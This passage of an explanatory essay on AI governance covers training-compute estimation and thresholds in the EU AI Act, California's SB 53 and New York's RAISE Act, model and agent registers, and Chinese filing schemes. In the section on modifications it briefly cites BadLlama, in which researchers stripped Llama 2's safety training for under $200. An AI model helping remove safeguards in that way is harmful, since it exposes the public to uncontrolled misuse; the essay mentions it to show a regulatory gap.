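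The United States can apply such a rule abroad because its companies design most of the chips and its export law also covers many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. The three researchers account for this in later work by distinguishing the country where a data centre stands from the home countries of the cloud company that runs it and the company that supplied its chips. Malaysia has authority over a data centre in Johor because it stands on Malaysian territory. If the data centre belongs to an American cloud company and contains Nvidia chips, the United States also has leverage over it through those two companies.

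The same imbalance affects who can read the records. BIS audits use Fleet Intelligence data, but the Malaysian government would have to ask for it or write its own reporting law. Malaysia has the leverage to do either, because it has data centres to inspect and companies that want permission to build more. A country without data centres, cloud companies or chipmakers has no such leverage. Its citizens may use AI models every day, but its national chip register would be almost empty, and its government would have to regulate those models through the companies that sell them there.

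## Measuring the compute used to train a model

A complete list of a company's chips would not show what the company had trained on them. The main laws on advanced AI therefore cover a model once its developer has used more than a certain number of floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it. FLOP serve the same purpose in these laws as hectares did in the French cadastre. But the French tax also depended on the quality class of each field, and AI law has no settled equivalent of these classes.

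### Two ways to reach the same number

A developer can estimate the total number of operations used in training instead of counting each one. The European Commission describes two ways to do this, one based on the model's design and the other on the hardware that trains it.

The design estimate starts with tokens, the words and parts of words into which developers cut the training text. For each token, a computer runs the model forwards to make a prediction, then backwards to work out how to adjust each parameter. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) and the backward pass about four. For a model with *P* parameters and *D* training tokens, the compute *C* is therefore:

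*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The hardware estimate multiplies the number of chips *N*, the length of the run in seconds *L*, each chip's peak speed *H* and the utilization *U*:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Utilization is the average share of peak speed that the chips reach. It is always well below 100 percent, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Suppose 16,000 chips run for 65 days, or 5.6 million seconds, at 40 percent utilization. Each has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about that of an H100 working with 16-bit numbers. The total is 16,000 × (5.6 × 10⁶) × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, which is again about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

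These figures resemble the ones Meta published in 2024 for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens using a reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anyone can repeat Meta's calculation, but the companies behind the most capable closed models generally don't publish the numbers that either formula needs.

Outsiders can also misapply the design formula. It is meant for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, but many recent models use only a fraction of them. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. With 15.5 trillion training tokens, the correct estimate is 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all the parameters would give 9.3 × 10²⁵ and wrongly place the model far above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

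### How far two observers can disagree

An outsider may know how many chips a developer used and for how long, but usually has to guess the utilization. The table shows how much that guess changes the compute estimate for the example run on 16,000 chips and for a shorter run on the same chips.

| Assumed utilization | 65-day run | 20-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 8.3 × 10²⁴ |
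| 40 percent | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 50 percent | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |

For the 65-day run, every observer in this range would put the model above the EU's threshold and below California's, which is 10²⁶. For the 20-day run, an observer who assumed 30 percent would put the model below the EU's threshold, and one who assumed 50 percent would put it above. They would disagree about any run on this cluster lasting between about 15 and 24 days.

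Few models should fall in such a narrow band by chance, because training compute varies by factors of thousands between models. But a developer that wants to avoid the law can plan to stop training at 9 × 10²⁴ operations, much as French peasants built houses with fewer windows to lower their taxes.

Uncertainty about a chip's peak speed can cause a larger error than uncertainty about its utilization. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an observer who doesn't know which the developer used could be wrong by a factor of two. The Commission tells developers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision, whereas the TPP rating in US export law weights operations by precision.

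An outsider who doesn't know the utilization can still set an upper limit on the compute, because no chip exceeds its peak speed. From a cloud provider's bill for the 65-day run, the outsider could calculate that these chips performed at most 9.0 × 10²⁵ operations on 16-bit numbers, which is under California's threshold. The bill would not show whether the developer had also rented chips from someone else.

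### What crossing a threshold triggers

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from cyberattack | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
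| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Similar, but with 72 hours to report an incident | January 2027 |

EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law treats such a model as posing systemic risk, a risk of large-scale harm specific to models with these capabilities. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission gained powers on 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict their release and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent model providers their first formal requests for information three weeks later.

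The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets California's threshold, which counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer can't avoid it by training with whole numbers. A developer above the threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Only these large developers face the law's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

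The final RAISE Act, which the governor signed in March 2026, uses the same compute and revenue tests. It raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations and exempts academic research at New York's accredited universities (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

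Officials had some freedom in choosing these numbers. The EU's lower figure of 10²³, which indicates a general-purpose model, is meant to match the compute that developers typically use to train a model with a billion parameters. The Commission's working paper had proposed 10²², as Orrick points out. The Commission then removed from its sample several academic and non-profit research models that it thought unrepresentative of the models the law should cover, and raised the figure tenfold.

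In the final sample of eight models, training compute follows model size only loosely. A model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, while one with only 600 million is above it, at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because its developer trained it on about eleven times as much text.

### What a developer has to count

The Commission's general rule is to count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes the main training run, later fine-tuning and the training of any other models whose weights the developer merges into the new one.

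Training compute also includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which is training material produced by an AI model. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them all to find the ten. The compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data does not count, since a developer may be unable to tell that data from other public text.

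Developers can leave out safety tests and failed experiments, even if the staff learned something from them. They can also leave out calculations repeated to save memory. Some developers discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass, which can add a third to the number of operations. A log of everything the chips did could therefore show a third more compute than the developer has to report.

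Any method is acceptable if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported estimate. A provider that estimates 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold, and its estimate would still be acceptable. Providers must report two significant figures, although the second adds little information with a margin this wide.

Developers allocate chips before a large run begins, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute at that point. If the estimate is over the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is under, they have to keep monitoring their use of compute throughout the model's life. SB 53 also applies from the start of training to anyone who intends to use enough compute, but it doesn't specify how to estimate the amount or what margin of error is acceptable.

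A company that modifies someone else's model may not know how much compute the original took. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the Commission provides substitute thresholds for this case. If the original poses systemic risk, the substitute is a third of 10²⁵, or 3.3 × 10²⁴. For the model in the worked example, a third of the true figure is 1.2 × 10²⁵. A company that used 5 × 10²⁴ to modify it would therefore become the provider of a new model only if the original figure was secret.

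### What the number misses

Distillation can make the compute count a poor measure of what a model can do. A developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and the Commission does not count the compute that went into the larger model. For example, the 400-billion-parameter model could generate a trillion tokens of private text, and the developer could train a 30-billion-parameter model on them.

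Generating text takes only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token, so generating the data takes 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹² = 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Training the small model takes 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹² = 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The total is just under 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, although the model that generated the data took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

If the developer had instead generated ten trillion tokens and kept the best tenth, the total would be 8.2 × 10²⁴. An outsider who knew only the small model's size and the trillion tokens it trained on would still calculate 1.8 × 10²³, about one forty-fifth of the total. If the developer published the synthetic data, the lower figure would be correct under the Commission's rules.

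As first signed, New York's RAISE Act also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* mentions this provision, which the amended law does not include.

Reinforcement learning is a different problem because the laws do count its compute. In it, a model attempts problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the computer adjusts the model's parameters to make successful approaches more likely. SB 53 and the RAISE Act name reinforcement learning, and the Commission's general rule covers it.

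An outsider who applies the design formula to the training text will miss all the compute used to generate the model's attempts, because the attempts are not part of that text. The hardware formula can also give a wrong result, since chips often have lower utilization when they generate text than when they train on it. The Commission leaves out the compute used to train a separate grading model.

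None of the thresholds includes the compute a model uses after its release. Many current models can use more compute on a difficult problem by writing out more steps or trying several approaches, and often do better as a result. The 400-billion-parameter model needs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it writes, so an answer of a million tokens takes a thousand times as much compute as one of a thousand tokens, although the training figure is the same for both. After writing 45 trillion tokens for its users, the model will have used as much compute in operation as in training.

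### A fixed threshold while AI gets cheaper

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, or standard test, has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster than that average, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 750-fold drop.

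These are costs of running a model, and they fall partly because chips get cheaper, so nobody can convert them directly into training compute. But they also fall because small models can now do what only large ones could before, and small models usually take less compute to train. Suppose the training compute needed for a given ability falls only threefold a year. An ability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP today would require about 10²⁵ in two years and 4 × 10²⁴ in three. California's law would stop covering new models with that ability almost immediately, and the EU's presumption would stop covering them in the third year.

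Meanwhile, more developers can afford to train models above a fixed compute threshold. With the chips in the worked example, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about seven million chip-hours, which would cost $14 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold in the coming months.

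The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but by April the Commission had not committed to a change.

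Raising the compute threshold would exempt developers whose models have become ordinary, but it would also exempt more small models with abilities that only the largest models had until recently. Lowering it would cover more of those small models, along with many harmless ones.

### Compute as a first filter

The AI researcher Sara Hooker made a broader case against these laws in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so governments are unlikely to choose a compute threshold in advance that separates dangerous models from safe ones. Smaller models have repeatedly outperformed larger ones, and developers can improve a model in ways that add little to its training compute.

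Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), accept that compute is a crude measure of risk but defend it as a first filter. They would use compute to identify which models deserve a closer look, and other evidence to decide what developers have to do about them. Compute suits this purpose because developers know it before training begins and can measure it cheaply, and outsiders can in principle check it.

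The disagreement depends partly on which of a filter's mistakes are worse. Flagging a harmless model creates some paperwork for the developer and takes up a regulator's time, but a dangerous model that the filter misses never gets a closer look. Hooker's examples of capable small models are therefore a more serious problem for the filter than the tens of ordinary models now crossing 10²⁵.

The EU has provisions for both kinds of mistake. A provider over the threshold can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, but it must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast test results. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission does not accept added safeguards as proof that a model is harmless, since in its view the risk remains and needs continued management. The standard also rises with the state of the art, so an exemption for a model of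 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP should become easier to get each year. This procedure is a little like a French landowner's objection to the class assigned to a field.

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, but it first has to find out about the model, and developers have no duty to notify it of models below the threshold. California has no such power. A model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier model there, however capable it is. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in future and that these might require more legislation.

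A compute threshold seems easier to defend as a filter than as a complete definition of risk. The case for the filter weakens each year that officials leave the threshold unchanged, and it depends on their having another way to learn about capable models below the threshold.

### Revenue, cost and capability tests

Legislators could use other measures that an outsider could check more easily than compute, and revenue is probably the easiest. Two accountants with the same books should arrive at similar totals, and companies listed on a stock exchange publish audited figures. New York originally defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models, then replaced this with a $500 million revenue test, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) describes. But revenue is a weaker guide to what models a company has trained. A company that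 had raised billions from investors and sold nothing would not count as large, whatever it had trained.

Both states apply a revenue test only to developers who have already crossed the compute threshold. A law based on revenue alone would also cover large companies in unrelated industries, such as supermarkets. Revenue is reasonable as a second test because it spares small companies some of the cost of compliance.

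A bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million, based on average cloud prices (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047*). In the worked example, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, or $139 million at $2 an hour. If the price fell below $1.44 an hour, the same run would cost less than $100 million and the bill would no longer cover it. As computing gets cheaper, a cost test automatically excludes models that fall below the threshold, even if they are just as dangerous. To check the cost of a run, an outsider could look up the market price but would still need the developer's chip-hours.

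Capability tests come closest to measuring what legislators care about. If they worry that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the obvious approach is to test whether it can. But getting two testers to agree is difficult. On a test of 200 questions, a model that can answer 70 percent of such questions will usually score between 64 and 76 percent, depending on which questions come up. More questions would reduce this error, but the score would still depend on how testers phrase the questions, which tools they allow and how long they let the model work.

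A developer may also have trained the model on the test's answers, deliberately or by accident. Outsiders can't test an unreleased model without the developer's permission or a legal power like the Commission's. A test of the finished model comes too late for a rule that has to apply before training starts, although developers can forecast its scores from smaller models.

The Commission considered it infeasible to list precisely which capabilities make a model general-purpose, but it has not ruled out using benchmarks later. A law could require testing for models trained above a compute threshold, then set each developer's duties based on the results. The two testers would still have to agree on a method, but would have far fewer models to test.

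SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend any updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists which companies to cover among the early design choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

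## Registers of models and agents

A regulator can do little with a compute estimate without knowing which model it describes, who built the model and how to contact them. A model register would keep these facts together. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most detailed design for one. Hadfield co-wrote the paper, which turns the 2023 call for a national register into something a legislature could copy.

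### What developers would file

Under this design, a developer must register any model that used at least 10²⁶ FLOP in training, learned from at least 10¹⁴ tokens, or uses at least 10¹² parameters per token. The compute threshold drops to 10²³ FLOP for a specialized model if its training data came mainly from a dangerous field, such as biological weapons or cyberattack, or if it demonstrably makes harm in that field easier. McKernon and colleagues set the thresholds just above the models of the time so that developers would not have to register old ones. The token threshold, for example, was about six times the size of Llama 3.1's training text, the largest then known.

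| Subject | What the developer files | What it can keep to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total and active parameters, the total within 10 percent | |
| Compute | FLOP for training and fine-tuning, within 10 percent | |
| Training data | Number of tokens, within 5 percent, and the types of data | Where the data came from and who owns the copyright |
| Architecture | The general type and the kinds of layers | Details that would let a rival copy it |
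| Hardware | Total computing capacity and any cloud provider | Where the data centres are |
| Tests | The methods and results of any tests it ran | |
| Security | How it protects the weights, data and code | |

The developer also gives its contact details, states which parts of the model are public, describes the model's uses in a few plain sentences and explains how it monitors the model after release. It has to confirm or update the entry twice a year.

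McKernon and colleagues made no test compulsory and set no pass mark, because they judged the science of testing AI models too immature. They distinguished registration from licensing, in which the government decides who may do something.

The design borrows from registers in other industries. Under the EU's REACH regulation, companies register every chemical they make or import in amounts above one tonne a year. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a database of unique identifiers for medical devices. US laboratories that handle certain dangerous germs and toxins must report who has access to them, and inspectors check these reports.

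Several of these industries register earlier than the AI proposal would require. Drug companies register before clinical trials, pesticide makers before manufacture, and nuclear operators from the design stage. An AI developer would have to register only before giving the public access to a model. McKernon and colleagues accept that an unreleased model could do harm, for instance if someone stole its weights. They chose the later date because the figures are more reliable by then, and because developers train many experimental models that they never release.

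As in Hadfield's earlier version, business customers would face fines for using a model that should be registered but is not. They could check whether a model is registered on a public search page, but the rest of its entry would be confidential. Developers who failed to register would pay a share of their annual turnover or a daily fine. A single fixed fine would be hard to set, because an amount that could ruin a university team could be trivial for a large company.

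Customers would therefore check that an entry exists, but they could not tell whether it was true. Inspectors check the entries in the germ and toxin register, while the design for the AI register leaves audits to later legislation.

### The schemes in force

Hadfield finds no registration regime specific to AI in the United States, where developers only register as ordinary businesses. But California requires developers to publish some of the information such a regime would collect, and China and the EU require filings.

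| | China's generative-AI filing | The EU's notification | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A service that could shape public opinion or mobilize people | A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | A new or substantially modified model above 10²⁶ operations |
| Contents | A security assessment, test questions and a list of blocked keywords | The compute estimate and how the provider made it | Release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, plus risk assessments from large developers |
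| Who can see it | The regulator, with a public list of filed services | The Commission, with a public list of systemic-risk models | Anyone |
| Entries | 1,245 services and 955 applications | Unclear, probably tens of models | One report per release, on the developer's own website |
| Legal effect | In practice, permission to offer the service | No permission needed, but extra duties apply | No permission needed, but large developers face penalties for not publishing |

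China's filings are the oldest of the three. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see online, took effect on 1 March 2022, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. Companies whose algorithms could influence opinion must report their name, the field of use and a self-assessment within ten days of publication. The government later added a separate filing for generative AI, which produces text, images and other material.

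The national regulator handles services built on a company's own model. Local offices register applications that call a filed model through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives the table's totals as of 31 October. In September and October, the regulators added 133 services and 224 applications.

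The list grew from 64 services at the end of 2023 to 302 a year later (Cui, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, 2025). It reached 748 by the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). Another 497 services were added in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 added in all of 2025.

Of the three schemes, only China's requires an application already on the market to display the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number. This lets users trace an application on their phone to a model and a company, which comes close to the customer check that McKernon and colleagues want.

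China's scheme has a different purpose, which McKernon and colleagues describe as mainly managing AI's effect on public opinion. Hadfield mentions a 2024 draft licensing standard that requires a model to answer a set percentage of questions "correctly", so the government decides which answers are correct. The scheme's trigger could miss a model that designs toxic chemicals for a few laboratories, because that model has no audience to mobilize.

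The lists' coverage is hard to estimate. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that in the first stage of a government campaign, regulators acted against more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules. That is over six times the number of entries on the two lists combined. But these products could have broken rules other than the filing requirement, so the comparison shows only that regulators found far more products than they had registered.

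The EU requires much less. The duties on a systemic-risk model apply as soon as it meets the threshold, whether or not the provider has notified the Commission, so the notification is more like a tax return than a licence. If the provider doesn't notify, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and fine the provider. A company based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it before putting a general-purpose model on the market, so that officials have someone to contact.

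A notification contains little beyond the compute figure, so the Commission has to learn about a model's behaviour by evaluating the model or by demanding documents, a power that Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes. In extreme cases, the Commission can also withdraw or recall a model, as a spokesperson said in September 2026 after incidents involving OpenAI's agents.

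Under *Article 52* of the EU AI Act, the Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, although it can leave out trade secrets. Even a complete list might not show which versions of a model are available in the EU, because EU law can treat many versions as one model. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission would not say which versions were available.

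California's SB 53 requires developers to publish their reports, so journalists and competitors can read them and may notice errors that an official would miss. But anyone who wants an overview has to collect the reports from each developer's website.

### Eight files from one training run

Suppose a company trains a large model and releases it with three compressed copies and four variants fine-tuned for, say, law, medicine, programming and conversation. Compression usually means storing each parameter with fewer bits. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 200 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the compressed copy runs on cheaper hardware, though it usually performs slightly worse.

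| What gets an entry | Entries for this release |
|---|---|
| Each file of weights | Eight |
| Each model family (McKernon and colleagues) | One full entry, with the other seven usually listed by name |
| Each large pre-training run (EU) | One |
| Each public service (China) | Depends on how many services the company offers |

A register of weight files would be the easiest to check. Each file can be identified by its hash, a short code calculated from its contents, and two inspectors with the same file will always get the same hash. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so anyone could easily produce many files that would each count as a new model. The training run is a much more stable unit to register, but an inspector who has only a file cannot always tell which run produced it and may have to rely on what the developer says.

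As a compromise, the proposal lets developers register related models as a family, much as the FDA lets a drug company put several strengths of the same pill in one application. This is attractive because families can be large. OpenAI's GPT-3 included eight models when the company announced it and has since grown to at least fifty. A new version needs a full entry only if it exceeds the family's most capable member by about 20 percent in size, compute, training data or a dangerous ability. A model released more than two years after the family's first registration has to start a new family.

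A developer could try to avoid full entries by keeping each new version under the 20 percent limit. Four successive versions, each with 19 percent more compute than the last, would double the total (1.19⁴ ≈ 2.0). The twice-yearly update should reveal this, but perhaps months after release. The register could prevent this by comparing each version with the last one that had a full entry.

Developers also have a reason to put everything in one family. McKernon and colleagues respond by holding all members of a family to the same rules, so a requirement triggered by the most dangerous member applies to the rest. The members must also be equally open. If the company in the example published the weights of its smallest copy and kept the others private, it would need two families.

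China registers AI services, which include more than model weights. Apple's AI service completed a filing to add tablets and laptops, according to a November 2026 headline on the Yicai news page *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). A register of weights would not need a new entry when a service is extended to another device.

### When a modification creates a new provider

The EU's one-third rule applies only to outside companies, so if the original developer makes all seven variants, the release in the example counts as one model, however much compute the variants take.

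If the original model was trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the one-third threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. A hospital software company that fine-tunes the model with 10²² FLOP has no duties as a model provider. A company that uses 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it becomes the provider of a new model and has to notify the Commission, because the original was already above the systemic-risk threshold. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, the new provider's duties cover only its changes, so it doesn't have to document training somebody else did.

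A modifier that doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model uses a substitute threshold, which is much lower if the model poses no systemic risk. Freshfields gives this lower threshold as a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says companies that modify models become providers only in exceptional circumstances, which spares thousands of small businesses from filing. But if three companies modified the model in turn, each using 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, they would together add 90 percent of the original compute, and none would become a provider.

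Small modifications can matter more than large ones. McKernon and colleagues cite BadLlama, a 2023 experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Even the full $200 would have bought only 100 H100-hours at $2 an hour, or about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP at 40 percent utilization. The 13-billion-parameter model they changed took about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP to train, roughly a thousand times as much, so the one-third rule would not cover such a change.

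### What the entry leaves out

Companies may never release some powerful models to the public. A company could use such a model only to write its own software or to help train the model's successor, and McKernon and colleagues' design would not require the company to register it. China's filings cover services that can influence the public, so they probably would not include the model either.

Early notification under the EU AI Act gives officials some warning, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Hadfield treats internal use as an open design question that depends on the risks. California goes furthest on internal use by requiring summaries of its risks.

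Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a register can identify the developer but not the people running copies. Anyone who has downloaded the file can pass it on, and nobody has to report the transfer. Suspending the entry might stop a cloud company from offering the model, but it would not affect a copy on a private server. A car register avoids this problem because each car has its own entry, while a single entry in a model register may cover thousands of copies.

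Meta has published the weights of Llama 3.1, which is well above the EU's threshold, so Hadfield's reason for playing down the problem no longer holds. Hadfield argued that open-weight models were considerably smaller than GPT-4 and so fell outside the definition of a frontier model. McKernon and colleagues want the register to record exactly which components are public, so that legislators could require stricter tests before release, when the tests would still have some effect.

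The same weights can also behave very differently depending on the tools and instructions they are given. One company might use a model to answer questions about train times, while another connects it to a bank account and tells it to pay invoices. The register would have the same entry for both uses. Adding a brief description of intended uses does not help much, because the second company may have thought of its use long after the developer filed the entry.

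Hadfield notes that outsiders have difficulty telling whether a company has changed the model behind its API, or which model handled a particular request. A customer who verified a model's registration in January could be using a different model by March without knowing it. Hadfield suggests that software could check the registration each time it calls the model.

### An address for an AI agent

Someone who has lost money to an AI agent needs to find whoever set it to work, and they cannot do that from the developer's entry in a model register. Hadfield therefore proposes a separate register of agents. She points out that to start a lawsuit, a claimant has to name a defendant and deliver legal papers to an address. Companies make this possible by registering an address and a person authorized to receive the papers, so a customer can sue without tracking down the shareholders.

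She illustrates the problem with a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, in which an agent must turn $100,000 into $1 million on an online shopping platform within a few months. The agent might order goods from a factory, rent a warehouse and hire people. If the agent never pays the factory, the factory's owner has a contract with a party they cannot identify. Agents in mid-2025 mostly stopped to ask for the user's name and card details before buying anything. An agent that works alone for days does not provide these details as it goes.

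What the register should contain depends on liability law. If the law holds the user or developer responsible, each agent's entry must identify that person or company. A legislature might instead make agents legal persons, able to own property, sign contracts and be sued. The register would then have to record each agent's assets and obligations, and the agent would need money or insurance to pay a claim. Under either system, if businesses had to check an agent's entry before dealing with the agent, revoking the entry could serve as an off-switch like the one Hadfield proposes for models.

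Private companies could run such registers for their own members. Hadfield doubts this would be enough, because an agent can harm people who never joined. The defence contractor in Arbel and colleagues' story, for example, had no agreement with the household whose assistant used its network.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), one of several proposals for agent identifiers, would assign one to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session. The paper compares these to aircraft identifiers, which pick out a particular Boeing 747 and also lead to information about other 747s. An investigator could use an agent's identifier to find out whom to contact and whether similar systems had caused trouble before.

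*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) focuses on how users give agents permission to act. It extends the protocols that let people sign in to one website with an account from another. The user gives the agent a digital credential that identifies them both and limits what the agent may do. A travel website could verify that a particular person had authorized a booking of up to $500 without relying on the agent's own statement.

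Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation" that humans would own and AI agents would run. A claimant could sue the corporation without having to decide how many agents ran it.

Listing every agent in a government register looks impractical. If 10,000 businesses each ran an agent that started 100 sub-agents a day, the register would gain a million entries daily, most for agents that had already finished. It seems more workable to register each responsible person or company once and give their agents credentials that point to that entry. This would provide the thin identity needed to assign liability.

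Credentials have the same weakness as the filings on chips, since a criminal's agent can show somebody else's credential or none at all. They would mainly help honest users prove who they are, unless websites and banks refused to deal with agents that had none. If businesses had a duty to check, as Hadfield proposes, they would have a reason to refuse.

### For whom, and with what authority

Even if every agent has an identifier, investigators may not be able to reconstruct what a group of agents did. Tallam (2026), in *The Khipu Problem*, names this difficulty after khipus, the knotted cords on which Inca officials kept records. Many khipus survive with their knots intact, but the institutions needed to read them are gone. Tallam argues that a company could similarly keep every log of its AI systems and still be unable to interpret them.

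Suppose an insurer's AI system rejects a claim for storm damage. One model reads the claim, a search tool collects documents, another company's model estimates the repair costs, and an employee approves the result. The customer had sent in a surveyor's report, but the system did not use it. A reviewer needs to know whether the search tool failed to find the report, found it but did not use it, or had no permission to open it. The reviewer cannot learn this from the rejection letter or the two models' register entries.

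Tallam calls the whole sequence a "distributed cognitive episode" and lists what a record of it has to preserve, besides the raw logs.

| What to preserve | In the insurance claim |
|---|---|
| The identity of the episode | Which log entries belong to this claim |
| The requester | The department for which the system was acting |
| The line of authority | Who allowed it to reject claims, and up to what amount |
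| The boundary | Which files and tools it had permission to use |
| The evidence | What it used, what it could have used, and what it could not reach |
| The software | Which models and versions ran |
| The outcome | The rejection, and whether anyone has reviewed it |

The record passes Tallam's test if an outsider can recover all of this without relying on the memory of the people who ran the system. The Virginia land description that began at a white oak would have failed a similar test.

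Different flaws in a record call for different responses. If the employee's approval is missing, the insurer knows what to look for and can try to recover it. If the log shows only that the employee opened the file for four seconds, reviewers may disagree about whether that counts as approval, so the insurer needs a procedure for settling the dispute. The worst case is a log that mixes hundreds of claims without showing which entries belong together. Tallam calls such evidence "structurally unreadable" and argues that some systems should stop before taking an important action if they cannot keep a better record of it.

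What the register should treat as one unit depends on what an authority wants to know. A test for dangerous chemistry knowledge can concern one model. A customer's appeal against an insurer's decision concerns one episode, and an audit of the insurer might cover all the permissions it gives its systems. The register therefore needs identifiers that let an investigator trace a decision to the software that made it, and from there to the model's entry.

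The argument is persuasive but untested. Tallam offers a framework but no experiment, and several parts of the framework rely on Tallam's own related papers. A reasonable test would be to give two outside reviewers the same records and compare their accounts of who authorized what. If they often disagreed, the list of fields would not be enough to make the records replicable.

Detailed logs also create a privacy problem that a short register entry does not. A log of everything an agent did for someone, including what it could have looked at, would reveal a great deal about that person. It would make sense for the company to keep the log and for the public register to list only the company's name and address, with a court or regulator able to demand the log.

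### Cost, secrets and small companies

The most common objection to registers is that they slow developers down. McKernon and colleagues reply that their design mostly requires information developers already have. They rejected the quarterly updates that the US Commerce Department had proposed in September 2024 because they thought these would put constant pressure on developers and reveal little more about safety than updates twice a year.

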